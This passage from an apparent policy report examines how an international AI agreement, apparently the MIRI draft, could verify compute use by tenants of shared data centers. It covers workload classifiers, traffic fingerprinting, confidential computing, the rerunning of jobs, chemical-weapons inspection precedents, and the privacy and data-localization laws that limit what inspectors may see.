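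Checking size first also gives a tenant more reason to split its work among several accounts so that each stays below the limit. Within one building, the operator can look for traffic between the accounts, but it can't see accounts that the tenant has with other providers.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives the probability that a job is a training run, and the user chooses how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. They expect a regulator to prefer a low threshold that catches nearly every training run, and a cloud company to prefer a higher one that bothers fewer customers. The treaty body should therefore set the threshold and test it with known jobs.

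### Comparing the readings with the tenant's report

Classification works better when the tenant has described the job, because checking a description is easier than identifying an unknown job. Heim and colleagues suggest a process in which software checks a large customer's declaration against the readings, and a person looks at the cases where the classifier is unsure.

Suppose the example tenant reports that it trained one model for 80 days and then ran the finished model for ten. At 34 percent utilization, the training took about 9.3 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold of 10^26. But the operator's classifier indicates training on all 90 days, which would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26. The classifier may be wrong about the last ten days, the tenant may have trained a second, smaller model and forgotten to report it, or the tenant may have continued the original run and broken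 the rules. The readings can show that the chips were probably still training, but not whether they were training the same model.

The difference is also small. The last ten days account for about 11 percent of the total, while the European Commission accepts errors of up to 30 percent in developers' own estimates. A mismatch this size should lead to questions but doesn't justify a penalty. If the tenant had reported 90 days of inference and the readings showed 90 days of training, an innocent explanation would be much harder to find.

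The operator should start with its own data, checking whether the log lists the right machines for the tenant, whether a meter was faulty and whether the classifier's training data included this type of chip. If the mismatch remains, the operator can ask the tenant for an explanation and pass both the readings and the answer to the public authority. For a large mismatch, telling the authority first would be safer, since a dishonest tenant could delete files once warned. The authority or the treaty body's inspectors could then examine saved copies of the model or have part of the job rerun, under the protections described in the next section.

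The operator would have to keep its hardware readings for as long as its other records, but this wouldn't be expensive. Nine readings a second from each of 40,000 chips over 90 days come to about 2.8 trillion numbers. At four bytes each, they would fit on one large hard drive. These records might count as personal data in some cases, which a later section covers.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording everything that enters and leaves a data center, whereas power meters and chip counters record what happens inside it. In their design, a device on the data center's external connection calculates a hash of all the data that passes through. A hash is a short code that identifies the data. The same data always produces the same code, and nobody can calculate the data from the code.

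The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the original data. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats each job and checks that it gives the same hash. An operator that used its chips for an undeclared job would have trouble passing these checks, because the chips couldn't have done all of the declared work as well. The inspectors don't have to check every record. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

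The device also has to stop the operator from smuggling out results in ways that the hashes would miss. It overwrites parts of each data packet that could contain a hidden message, and it sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because optical splitters in the fiber cables give both the operator and the inspectors a copy of the signal to check what the device is doing.

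Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested any of this on real hardware. They mention a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips running a chatbot could send out about 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They argue that specialized hardware can close the gap, since similar equipment for cleaning and copying network traffic already works at 100 gigabits per second or more. They also estimate that the hard drives for a year of original data would cost about 22.5 million euros, less than 1 percent of the data center's cost.

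The largest weakness identified is that an operator could hide information in the AI model's answers. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Methods that make the model give exactly the same answer every time would reduce the leak, but they are still under development.

The proposal has a more basic limit for enforcing a ban on large training runs, because training can go on for months with little outside traffic. The hashes might contain no sign of it until the tenant tried to copy the finished model elsewhere or let customers use it. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device targets the removal of results and doesn't directly prevent hidden work. They suggest additional recording devices on the network between the chips, where signs of training would be much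 easier to find.

The design also assumes that one company operates the cluster, uses it to run language models and has all of the original data. In a shared facility, thousands of tenants use the same connection, which causes several problems:

- **The operator doesn't have the original data.** Many tenants encrypt their traffic all the way to their own machines. The device could still hash the encrypted data, but each tenant would have to keep its own copy and the keys to unlock it.
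- **One hash may cover several tenants.** If the device hashes 150 packets at a time, they may come from dozens of accounts, and checking one hash would mean asking all of those tenants for their data. The device would have to calculate separate hashes for each account, using the operator's records of which network addresses belong to whom.
- **Many jobs are hard to repeat.** A language model can be made to give the same answer to the same question. The result of a card payment depends on the customer's balance at that moment, so repeating it later may give a different result.
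- **The device slows everyone down.** Holding packets back to hide their timing adds perhaps 10 to 100 milliseconds. Someone reading a chatbot's answer wouldn't notice, but a payment company or a video service might.

The best solution is probably to fingerprint only the large tenant's traffic. Cankaya and colleagues note that the devices could sit at any level between the outside connection and the machines, perhaps with one for each group of several thousand chips. The operator could put the example tenant's 40,000 chips in a separate part of the network and place the devices at its edge. The devices would also have to cover links to the rest of the building, or the tenant could pass its results through a second account. The bystander tenants' own traffic to the outside would not be fingerprinted. This works only if the operator knows which tenant to separate before the rental starts, so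 it depends on the size check.

### Article VII of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft gives all of these methods a legal basis in Article VII, which covers verifying how chips are used. States must accept continuous on-site verification of "total chip usage" in declared clusters. The treaty body chooses the methods, which can include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and mechanisms on the chips themselves, some of which could switch the chips off remotely. It can also have the operator declare what the chips are doing and then rerun some of the declared jobs to check.

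Scher and colleagues describe research on verification as "nascent" and think that current remote monitoring systems probably have security flaws that chip owners could exploit. They therefore expect inspectors to be on site continuously at first. As a precedent, they cite the US nuclear regulator, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

Article VII doesn't mention tenants, and its wording suits a cluster with a single user better than a shared one. The phrase "total chip usage" could mean the use of each chip or just a total for the building. If the operator reported only a building total, inspectors could know how many operations a data center performed in a month without knowing whether one tenant ran 40 percent of them or 5,000 tenants ran equal shares. The operator's declaration should therefore list the chips, hours and estimated operations for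 each tenant above the size limit. It could combine the other tenants into a single total.

The treaty body may also restrict what the chips can do. According to Scher and colleagues, training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could keep a cluster from being used for training. This might suit a tenant that only runs a chatbot. Using slow cables throughout a shared facility would also slow down other tenants whose permitted work needs fast connections, such as weather simulations. The draft also allows limits on numerical precision to help separate AI from other work. These limits would do little to catch hidden training, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes precision as an unreliable way to tell training from inference.

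The rules for sensitive facilities cause a similar problem. Article VII lets the treaty body use different methods for different clusters, with less physical access for foreign inspectors where national security is involved. If an intelligence agency rents machines in a commercial data center, its government could ask for lighter inspection of the whole cluster. If the request were granted, an AI developer in the same building would also be inspected less closely. The treaty body could prevent this by applying the exception only to the agency's own machines, if the operator can show which ones they are.

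Knowing which tenant runs a job matters most when verification fails. If the treaty body decides its methods can't give enough assurance that AI hardware isn't being used for anything prohibited, Article VII requires the hardware to be powered off, but the draft doesn't specify how much of it. In the example facility, doubts about one tenant could lead to the shutdown of 40,000 chips or all 100,000, including those used to read hospital scans. With a reliable log of which tenant has which chips, inspectors could shut down only the machines in question and leave the other tenants' work running.

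## Protecting trade secrets during reporting and inspection

All of these checks reveal information that a company would rather keep to itself. The log that links chips to tenants is also a list of the operator's customers, and rerunning a training job requires the tenant's code. If inspectors or operators could pass this information on, companies would lobby against the agreement and some governments would refuse to join it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that negotiators of past treaties needed to prevent leaks that endangered national security and worried somewhat less about trade secrets. For AI the two concerns overlap, because one model can be both a company's main product and something its government doesn't want a rival state to have.

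### What each party could lose

The tenant has the most to lose. If its model has a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each, the weights take up two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. The tenant in the example facility would have spent about $173 million on chips to produce them. A company that copies the weights can use the model the same day, whereas one that steals a chemical formula still has to build a plant. The code may be worth even more, since it also helps with the next model. Even a short report filed before a run could reveal the tenant's research plans. The tenant may also have to list failed experiments to explain its computing bill, and that list would save a competitor from repeating them.

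A tenant's secrets might leak through the operator, since Microsoft, Google and Amazon all develop AI models as well as rent out chips. They might also leak through an inspector who later joins a competitor, or through a foreign government that shares the tenant's model with its own companies. Tenants already accept similar risks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a developer could lose its secrets through bribery even in its own data center. But a developer can choose and fire its own employees, and it would have no such power over an inspector.

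An operator's secrets are its capacity, prices, customers and security design. If a competitor learned that one tenant rents 40 percent of the building and that its contract ends in March, it could offer that tenant a better deal. The tenant would also bargain harder if it knew how much of the building would stand empty without it. Plans of the cameras, locks and network would help a thief or a saboteur. Operators take these risks seriously, which may be why none of the experts interviewed for the 2023 census gave a chip count. Some of this information is already public, though, because analysts publish estimates for large sites.

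Bystander tenants can fairly object that the agreement has nothing to do with them. An inspector who reads the facility's network logs might see that a drug company tripled its computing last month, or which banks use a particular fraud-checking service. If inspectors copied a shared storage system, they would take the bystanders' files along with the large tenant's. A bystander may also have promised its own customers that no outsider will see their data. A company's sales forecasts deserve protection even if they contain no personal data. The next section covers the legal rules on personal data.

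### Matching the check to the secret

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers declarations about who owns chips less sensitive than declarations about how companies use them, because declarations of use would include weights and algorithms that a competitor could profit from directly. An enemy might use a list of data centers to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar danger.

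The paper distinguishes only two levels of sensitivity, but much of the information in a shared facility is more sensitive than a chip count and less sensitive than a model. The table uses more levels, ordered from least to most sensitive. Its last column suggests the least revealing check that would still answer the treaty body's question.

| Information | What the treaty body needs to know | Least revealing check |
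|---|---|---|
| Location, owner and number of chips | Could the facility host a covered run? | A register, with inspectors counting the chips in a random sample of racks |
| Each tenant's chips and hours | Could this tenant have carried out a covered run? | The operator names only the tenants whose ceiling reaches the threshold |
| Hardware readings | Was the tenant training a model or using one? | Software on site analyzes the readings and reports only the type of job |
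| Total FLOP, starting model, purpose | Was the run within the limit? | A signed statement that the total was below the limit, without the exact figure |
| Code and training data | Did the run use only permitted methods? | A test that reports pass or fail, or a review on site |
| Weights | Did the declared run produce this model, and is it dangerous? | Tests on a secured cluster that releases only the results |

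No question about training runs depends on prices, so the table omits them, and operators should be able to black them out of any contract they show. Inspectors need to know whether a site is secure, but they can look at the plans in the operator's office and report only whether the site meets the standard.

The first three rows require little or nothing from the tenant, because the operator already has most of the information. However, the raw readings can reveal a model's architecture. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores whether a chip's supply current can confirm a tenant's declarations. The same measurements might help a competitor, so they should stay in the building.

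If a tenant says it only uses finished models, inspectors may not need its readings, because slow cables could keep its chips from training a large model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing the tenant's code.

Pass-or-fail tests protect large secrets better than small ones. Each answer gives the inspectors one bit of information, and a trillion-parameter model contains 16 trillion bits, so nobody could steal the weights this way. But ten well-chosen tests can identify one of 1,024 possible training settings. The tenant could ask to see the tests beforehand, but that would make cheating easier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a compromise in which an approved program lets the tests run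 the model but not read individual weights. The agreement should also limit the number of tests.

### Signed statements from the chips

Confidential computing is hardware protection that hides a tenant's code and data from the operator and can certify chosen facts about them. Suppose inspectors want to know whether the example tenant's run stayed below 10^26 FLOP. In principle, the chips could tell them in five steps:

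1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The operator owns the chip but can't read the key.
2. The tenant and the inspectors agree on a small program that will count operations. Both sides read its code in advance.
3. When the machines start, the chips sign a statement listing the software they have loaded. If the list is correct, the tenant releases the keys that unlock its own code and data.
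4. The job runs in protected memory, which the operator can't read.
5. At the end, the chips sign a second statement that the total was below 10^26 FLOP. The inspectors check the signature and learn nothing else about the run.

The tenant has to agree to the counting program, and the operator has to install suitable chips and turn the feature on. The tenant, the operator and the inspectors all have to trust the chip maker.

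Companies already use parts of this approach. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's cloud offers a service that runs language models in protected machines and lets outsiders verify which versions it has approved, and Anthropic has published a design that also protects users' prompts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

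These examples involve using or testing a finished model. A covered run needs the same protection across thousands of chips at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that confidential computing on AI chips still needs research before governments can rely on it, and that it doesn't yet work for jobs on more than one GPU. The multi-GPU claim may be out of date, because it comes from an older source that also reported that Nvidia had suggested adding multi-GPU support to its next generation of chips.

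A determined government might also break the protection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. The paper expects existing AI chips to have flaws too, some of which nobody could repair after manufacture. Replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Even if the chips were secure, a Chinese inspector might not trust a signature from an American chip unless the manufacturer disclosed much of its design, which would sacrifice the manufacturer's trade secrets to protect the tenant's.

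Hiding a job from the operator also makes it harder to check. The operator can still count the tenant's machines and read the power meters, but it can't examine the job itself, and a protected chip may turn off some of its counters because they could leak secrets. Inspectors who record the traffic between chips have a similar problem, because encrypted recordings are of little use unless somebody shares the key. An agreement should therefore allow a covered run on protected chips only if the chips sign a statement about the run. If the signature were false, the operator might have little evidence to contradict it, so the agreement should also keep the outside power meters as a second source.

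### Rerunning part of a job

Inspectors can also check a tenant's report by repeating some of the work on computers that both sides trust. During the run, the example tenant would save the state of its model every hour and give the inspectors a hash of each copy. Afterward, the inspectors would choose some hours at random. For each one, the tenant would send the saved state, the code and that hour's data to a secured cluster, which would repeat the training and compare the result with the next saved copy. The hashes would stop the tenant from changing its copies after it learned which hours the inspectors had chosen.

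A 90-day run has 2,160 hours. If the tenant had lied about a tenth of them, checking 22 hours at random would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one false hour. Repeating 22 hours of work by 40,000 chips would take a cluster of 2,000 chips about 18 days and cost $1.8 million at two dollars per chip-hour, or 1 percent of the tenant's bill. Hourly copies of a trillion-parameter model would also need about 26 petabytes of storage, or nearly 900 large hard drives, at 12 bytes per parameter. The 12 bytes cover the weights and the records that training software commonly keeps about them.

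The inspectors need to know that the cluster runs the code as written, and the tenant needs to know that nothing leaks out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the inspectors' side supply and operate the computers while the inspected side controls the space around them. The inspected side's guards would search people as they left, block radio signals with a metal enclosure and limit how much information left. In a shared facility, the tenant should choose those guards, because it may not trust the operator or the host state with its model. The operator only has to store the saved copies and supply its log.

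Nobody appears to have built such a cluster for an AI agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and recommends starting work on it early. The inspectors would also have to choose the cluster's chips. They might worry about hidden functions if they bought the same kind as the tenant's, but with another kind, the tenant would have to convert its code and the results would match less closely. Simulating the tenant's chips in software would cost about 10,000 times as much, according to an expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

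A tenant might be able to invent a training record that passes a rerun, and researchers are still looking for ways to detect this. A rerun also confirms only the work that the tenant declared, so inspectors have to compare that work with the operator's totals to find out whether the tenant did anything else.

### Reading the code on site

Until better technology is ready, inspectors could check data centers in person. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often replace technical methods, most of which needed years of development when the report came out in 2024.

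A careful review might work as follows. The tenant loads its code and a copy of the data onto computers with no outside connection, in a room that the operator provides but the operator's staff can't enter. The inspectors leave their phones and drives outside. One of the tenant's engineers answers their questions, and the computers record every file the inspectors open. The inspectors write a short conclusion, and the tenant checks it for secrets before it leaves the room. If the two sides disagree about a sentence, the treaty body needs a quick way to settle the dispute, or the tenant could delay an unfavorable report indefinitely.

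The inspectors would still need software to search the data, because the example tenant's 17 trillion tokens are roughly 13 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 97,000 years to read them. The tenant would want to examine the search software before letting it access the data.

The tenant also has to trust the inspectors not to use what they remember. It can stop two terabytes of weights from leaving the room, but an inspector could memorize a training method that took a year to discover, since it may fit in one sentence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers several ways to reduce this risk. Tests written entirely in advance would show inspectors very little, but someone would have to anticipate every trick a tenant might try. AI agents could investigate more flexibly and then have their memories erased, though in 2025 it was unclear when they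 would be reliable enough. The most extreme suggestion is to isolate human inspectors who volunteer for it.

An agreement could ban inspectors from working for AI developers for several years after their inspection work. Inspectors could also come from countries without a large AI industry. A foreign tenant might find them easier to trust than officials from the United States or China, but finding enough people there who could read the code would take time.

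### A separate zone for covered runs

The simplest way to protect bystander tenants is to keep their work out of the area that inspectors can inspect freely. The operator could divide the example facility into ten blocks of 10,000 chips, each with its own door, power meter, storage and network equipment. The large tenant would use four blocks, and the bystanders would use the other six. Inspectors would have free access to the four covered blocks. Elsewhere they would only count chips, check power meters and make sure no undeclared cable crossed the boundary.

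This needs no new technology, but it does need planning before the tenants move in, because the operator can't easily rebuild its network afterward. The operator does most of the work, and the tenant has to accept machines in the assigned blocks. The inspectors must trust that they have found every connection between the inspected and uninspected blocks. They must also trust that the large tenant hasn't rented more machines in the uninspected blocks under another name, though the operator's log and the size check reduce this risk.

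The blocks will sometimes not match the number of chips a tenant needs. If the tenant wanted 42,000 chips, the operator would have to reserve 50,000 and leave 8,000 idle, which would cost about $384,000 a day. Smaller blocks would waste less but require more doors, meters and switches. The operator would presumably pass the cost on to the large tenant, which seems fair because that tenant's run is the one being inspected.

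Article V of the MIRI draft includes a different kind of separation, under which parties "aim to avoid" housing AI chips in the same facility as unrelated non-AI computers. Scher and colleagues admit that this may not be worth the trouble, since data centers commonly mix the two. This separation would do little for a hospital that reads its scans on AI chips, because those chips would stay in the same facility as the large tenant's. The draft's low reporting threshold would make a separate zone much less useful, since the zone might have to include most of the building.

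### What chemical inspectors may see

Chemical companies raised the same objection to the Chemical Weapons Convention because they didn't want foreign inspectors to learn their formulas and production methods. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires inspectors to remove only the minimum confidential information they need from a plant, and it lets the OPCW share that information internally only with people who need to know it. The head of the OPCW must report on these arrangements every year.

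The OPCW (1997) added a detailed confidentiality policy with a classification system. More sensitive categories receive stronger protection, and a state may classify the information it submits (OPCW, 2008). An AI agreement could treat each row of the table above as a separate category. The host state should have to ask the tenant which category to use, because government officials may not recognize which line of a training report is valuable.

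Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection. The convention allows "managed access", which lets the inspected state protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether a sample contains listed chemicals or traces of them. It can also have the inspectors enter a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random, instead of all of them. If the state refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way.

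Some of the methods used in chemical inspections would work in a data center. Inspectors could choose racks at random and use a test that reports only whether a banned method is present, similar to the restricted chemical analysis. But a chemical company can cover its control panel and still give inspectors a sample from the pipe. In a data center, logging off the computers would hide most of the evidence, and the code that inspectors need to check may itself be the trade secret. An AI agreement would therefore need secured rooms and clusters as well as rules about where inspectors may go.

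The evidence on how well these protections work is mixed. OPCW inspectors have visited ordinary chemical plants thousands of times, which suggests that companies can tolerate the routine rules. However, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so managed access went untested in the situation negotiators designed it for. The United States also seems to have doubted the safeguards, since its 1998 law carrying out the convention forbids sending samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. There is little public evidence on how often companies lost secrets, and a company might never find out that an inspector had passed on a formula.

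Companies also have limited remedies. The OPCW Preparatory Commission, which drafted the organization's rules before the convention took effect, planned a special commission to settle confidentiality disputes. That body handles disputes between a state and the organization, so a company would need its government to take up the case. Under the convention, the OPCW also isn't liable if its staff break confidentiality. A tenant whose model was worth hundreds of millions of dollars would probably ask for stronger remedies.

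### The MIRI draft's rules

The MIRI draft includes some protections a tenant would want. Under Article IV, the treaty body's staff get only supervised access to the training data. The system must log their access and have safeguards against copying and disclosure suited to the data's sensitivity. Staff can review the code and data at the training facility or through another secure method that the treaty body approves, but they may not remove data or storage devices. Scher and colleagues list trade secrets, health information and banking data among the information these rules should protect. A tenant that refuses sufficient access may lose permission for its training run.

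The draft doesn't specify who supervises the access. An operator's employee would be the obvious choice in a shared facility, but the operator would then see the tenant's data, so the tenant should supply the supervisor and receive a copy of the access log.

A more serious problem is that the state must give the treaty body saved copies of the model on request, including the finished one. Inspectors can't remove a disk, but the tenant may have to send them its contents. Article X requires the treaty body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. But Article XIII says that parties won't gain access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. The draft doesn't explain which article takes priority if a tenant hands over its weights under Article IV and China asks for them under Article X.

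The rules for challenge inspections have a similar weakness. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information and pass on to the Executive Council only what is relevant to the agreement. But the Council's first two members are the United States and China, and both countries can get any other collected information from the treaty body.

A tenant with an original training method faces another risk. It would have to submit the method for the treaty body's approved list, and other developers would learn about the method if they could read the list. To prevent this, the treaty body could approve the method under a code number, for that tenant only, and keep the description secret.

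The treaty body's director may also share detailed information about a model with governments or the public if this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. The draft doesn't require the director to tell the model's owner first, or to leave out details that aren't needed for that purpose. It provides for precautions to protect commercial secrets, but gives the tenant no hearing or compensation if those precautions fail.

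The models at stake would be fairly cheap to train, which weakens the tenant's complaint a little. A training run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would cost roughly $1.7 million in chip time at two dollars per chip-hour, about a hundredth of the example tenant's bill. The code and data could still be worth far more than that, and the treaty body may allow larger runs for some purposes, such as medical technology. Scher and colleagues count leaks of sensitive information among their proposal's risks but consider a race to superintelligence much worse.

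The current draft would probably not satisfy a commercial tenant, especially one from a third country that competes with American and Chinese developers. The United States and China want the unfiltered information because neither will rely on the treaty body's word. They could get much of the same assurance by sending their own analysts to a secured cluster, where each could run approved tests on the model and take home the results. The weights would stay inside, and the treaty body would keep only a hash to show that nobody had swapped the model between tests. Both governments would have to give up the right to a copy, and each would have to trust a computer that the other had helped set up.

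## Customer data under privacy and localization laws

Much of the data in a shared facility concerns individuals, such as patients whose scans a hospital sends for analysis. Unlike companies with trade secrets, these people have no chance to negotiate how inspectors treat their information. Privacy laws protect them, and several countries also restrict what a company may give to a foreign government. An operator that obeys an inspector in one country may therefore break the law in another.

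The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the most influential of these laws. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A "controller" decides why and how to use the data, and a "processor" handles it on the controller's behalf. In a rented data center, the tenant is usually the controller of the data it stores, and the operator is its processor. A processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions unless EU or member state law requires otherwise, so an order from any other government is not an exception.

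### Identity records, usage readings and content

The operator's identity and billing records are only partly personal data. The GDPR doesn't protect companies as such, so it doesn't cover a corporate tenant's name or the size of its bill. The names of the tenant's owners, their passport copies and an engineer's login address are personal data. Because the operator collects these for its own purposes, it is the controller and needs its own legal grounds to keep or disclose them.

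EU privacy law affects the duty to keep records. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, states in *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) that a company can't use its own "legitimate interests" to justify storing personal data in case the police ask for it later, if the storage has nothing to do with its business. An operator in the EU could probably keep identity checks for seven years, as California's SB 1047 would have required, only if a law ordered it to.

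Usage measurements mostly describe machines. A chip's temperature becomes personal data only if someone can connect it to a person, such as the engineer whose account started the job or a researcher who rents capacity in her own name. The operator is normally the controller when it uses the readings for billing or planning, and a processor when it collects them only for the tenant. Network logs need more care because they can contain the IP addresses of people who visit a tenant's website.

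Removing names from the readings helps, but it doesn't always stop them from being personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the same data can be personal for one organization and not for another. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the data stays personal for the controller and its processors, but not for an independent recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. An inspector who sees only account numbers might be such a recipient. However, the Court held earlier, in *Breyer*, that a legal power to obtain the missing name can count as a way to identify someone. If the same inspector can order the operator to reveal who is behind each number, the readings are probably still personal data. The treaty body could have one team analyze the readings and require a separate decision before anyone asks for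 names.

The third kind is content, meaning the files that tenants store or train on. The tenant is usually the controller, but an AI company that trains a model for a hospital may itself be a processor. The hospital is then the controller, the operator is a sub-processor, and the tenant can't authorize disclosure on its own. Health data needs an additional legal ground because the GDPR treats it as especially sensitive. The trained model may also contain personal data. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that models trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous, since outsiders can sometimes extract training data from a model.

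The EU may soon change some of these rules. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that the member states' governments had agreed on a negotiating position, which would keep the definition of personal data and add an article on when data without names still counts as personal. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports criticism from the privacy group noyb, which expects that under the new text user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR and companies would largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. The text would also make it easier to train AI on personal data, though Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions extra safeguards where that data is sensitive. The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, so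 the existing rules still apply. The changes mainly concern companies' own use of data and would do little to help an inspector who wants to see it.

### Laws on foreign access

Four of the five rules in the table limit disclosure to foreign authorities. The US rule instead requires providers to produce data held abroad. The table shows the Chinese rules as adopted in 2021.

| Rule | Data it covers | Main effect | Route through an international agreement |
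|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 48 | Personal data under the GDPR | A foreign order has no automatic legal force in the EU | An agreement in force with the EU or a member state can make the order enforceable |
| EU Data Act, Article 32 | Non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU | Providers must prevent foreign government access that conflicts with EU or national law | The same as in Article 48; without an agreement, three conditions apply |
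| US CLOUD Act | Data a provider controls, wherever it is | The provider must produce it in response to a valid US order | Separate agreements let approved governments send orders to US providers |
| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | All data stored in mainland China | No disclosure to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval | Chinese authorities handle requests under treaties or on the basis of reciprocity |
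| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Personal information stored in mainland China | The same ban, for the company that decides how to use the data | The same |

The European Data Protection Board interprets Article 48 of the GDPR as applying to official requests from any kind of foreign authority, including tax offices and drug regulators, and to every way of making data accessible. Before answering, the company needs a legal basis for disclosing the data and a separate ground for transferring it out of the EU, and the foreign request itself provides neither.

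The Data Act extends similar protection to data that isn't personal, which could include a tenant's code. Under Article 32 (as published on EUR-Lex), a provider may sometimes comply with a foreign order that risks breaking EU law, even if no agreement covers the order. The foreign legal system must require the order to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, for instance by linking it to certain suspects. A court must also be able to review the provider's objections and take account of the data owner's legal interests. A treaty inspection that picks tenants at random has no suspect, so it would probably fail the first condition.

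The procedure is also slow relative to a training run. The provider may ask a national authority whether the order meets the conditions, and may refuse the order if the authority does not reply within a month. If the provider complies, it must disclose only the minimum data and normally tell the customer first.

The parts of both EU articles that recognize agreements refer to orders from a "third country", meaning a state outside the EU. The treaty body would be an international organization, so it might have trouble using the route that the articles offer to states. The rules would still apply to it, since the GDPR's transfer rules cover international organizations and Article 32 also requires providers to prevent unlawful "international" access. An AI agreement should therefore specify the legal effect of the treaty body's own requests.

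The US CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. US investigators demanded the emails in 2013, and Congress passed the act in 2018 before the Supreme Court could decide the case, according to Biometric Update's *From data residency to tech sovereignty*. The act requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control" whether it is inside or outside the United States, according to the text on GovInfo. Investigators still need a warrant or other legal process, which a treaty inspector has no power to issue.

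US law also limits what an operator can voluntarily give inspectors. The Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act amended, generally bars cloud providers that serve the public from disclosing the contents of customers' files unless the customer consents or another listed exception applies.

The agreements that the CLOUD Act allows with other governments are a poor model for shared inspections. They concern serious crime, and under the text on GovInfo the foreign government may not issue an order to get information for the United States or a third government, whereas a treaty body exists to share findings among governments. The agreements do help with conflicts of law, because a provider can ask a US judge to cancel or narrow an order that would make it break the law of a country with such an agreement. The United Kingdom and Australia have them, but no agreement with the EU appears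 to be in force, so an operator with European data has to rely on more general and less predictable legal principles.

Some European governments would rather keep American companies out of sensitive work. The Dutch government blocked the US firm Kyndryl from buying a cloud company that supports the national login system, although there is no public evidence that American authorities ever sought data from it, according to Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus*. In June the European Commission proposed a cloud law with four levels of sovereignty. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) claims that no US provider could legally meet its standards. The US Secretary of State told diplomats in a November 23 cable to oppose such measures, while the Commission says its proposal is open to like-minded partners.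 Europeans who distrust American warrants may be even less willing to accept an inspection system that includes both the United States and China.

The United States has similar worries about China. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted transactions that give China and several other countries access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data, including health data on more than 10,000 people. The rule exempts transactions that an international agreement requires or authorizes. A Chinese inspector's access to an American tenant's patient files could therefore depend on how precisely the AI agreement describes that access.

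**China.** Two laws require approval from Chinese authorities before data stored in China is given to foreign "judicial or law enforcement" bodies. The Data Security Law covers any organization in China, so it would apply to an operator there as well as its tenants. The Personal Information Protection Law covers the company that decides how to use the data, usually the tenant. A European tenant that kept scans of European patients in Shanghai might therefore need Chinese approval before showing them to an American official. A technical inspector may not count as a judicial or law enforcement body, but a cautious company would ask for approval anyway. China's separate export rules could also apply. A company that sends sensitive personal information on more than 10,000 people abroad in a year normally needs a government security assessment.

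### What an agreement changes

Because these laws recognize international agreements, an AI agreement could supply the missing legal authority without necessarily requiring every government to rewrite its privacy law. But an agreement that only requires states to cooperate would provide much less of that authority than one that lets inspectors approach companies.

According to the European Data Protection Board, an agreement that allows direct requests to companies can create a legal obligation to answer, which satisfies the first step of the test. If an agreement only provides for cooperation between authorities, the Board says a company that receives a direct request should generally refer the sender to its national authority. Article IV of the MIRI draft puts the duty to report on the state, so it looks more like the second kind. A European tenant that received an email from the treaty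 body asking for its training data should probably forward the email to its government.

The agreement must also pass the second step, which requires safeguards that protect people about as well as EU law does. Without them, the company must find another ground for the transfer. The GDPR has an exception for important reasons of public interest, but the European Data Protection Board interprets it narrowly, as applying mainly to occasional transfers. The exception might cover a single emergency inspection, but it would be a weak basis for checking every large training run.

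A state could also use this system to avoid inspection by joining the agreement and then passing a localization law that forbids companies to show inspectors anything. International law ordinarily doesn't let a state use its own laws to excuse breaching a treaty, but the state could still fine or arrest the operator's staff. Before the agreement takes effect, the parties should have to list conflicting laws and either change them or agree on another way to carry out the check.

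### A tenant that trains on patient data

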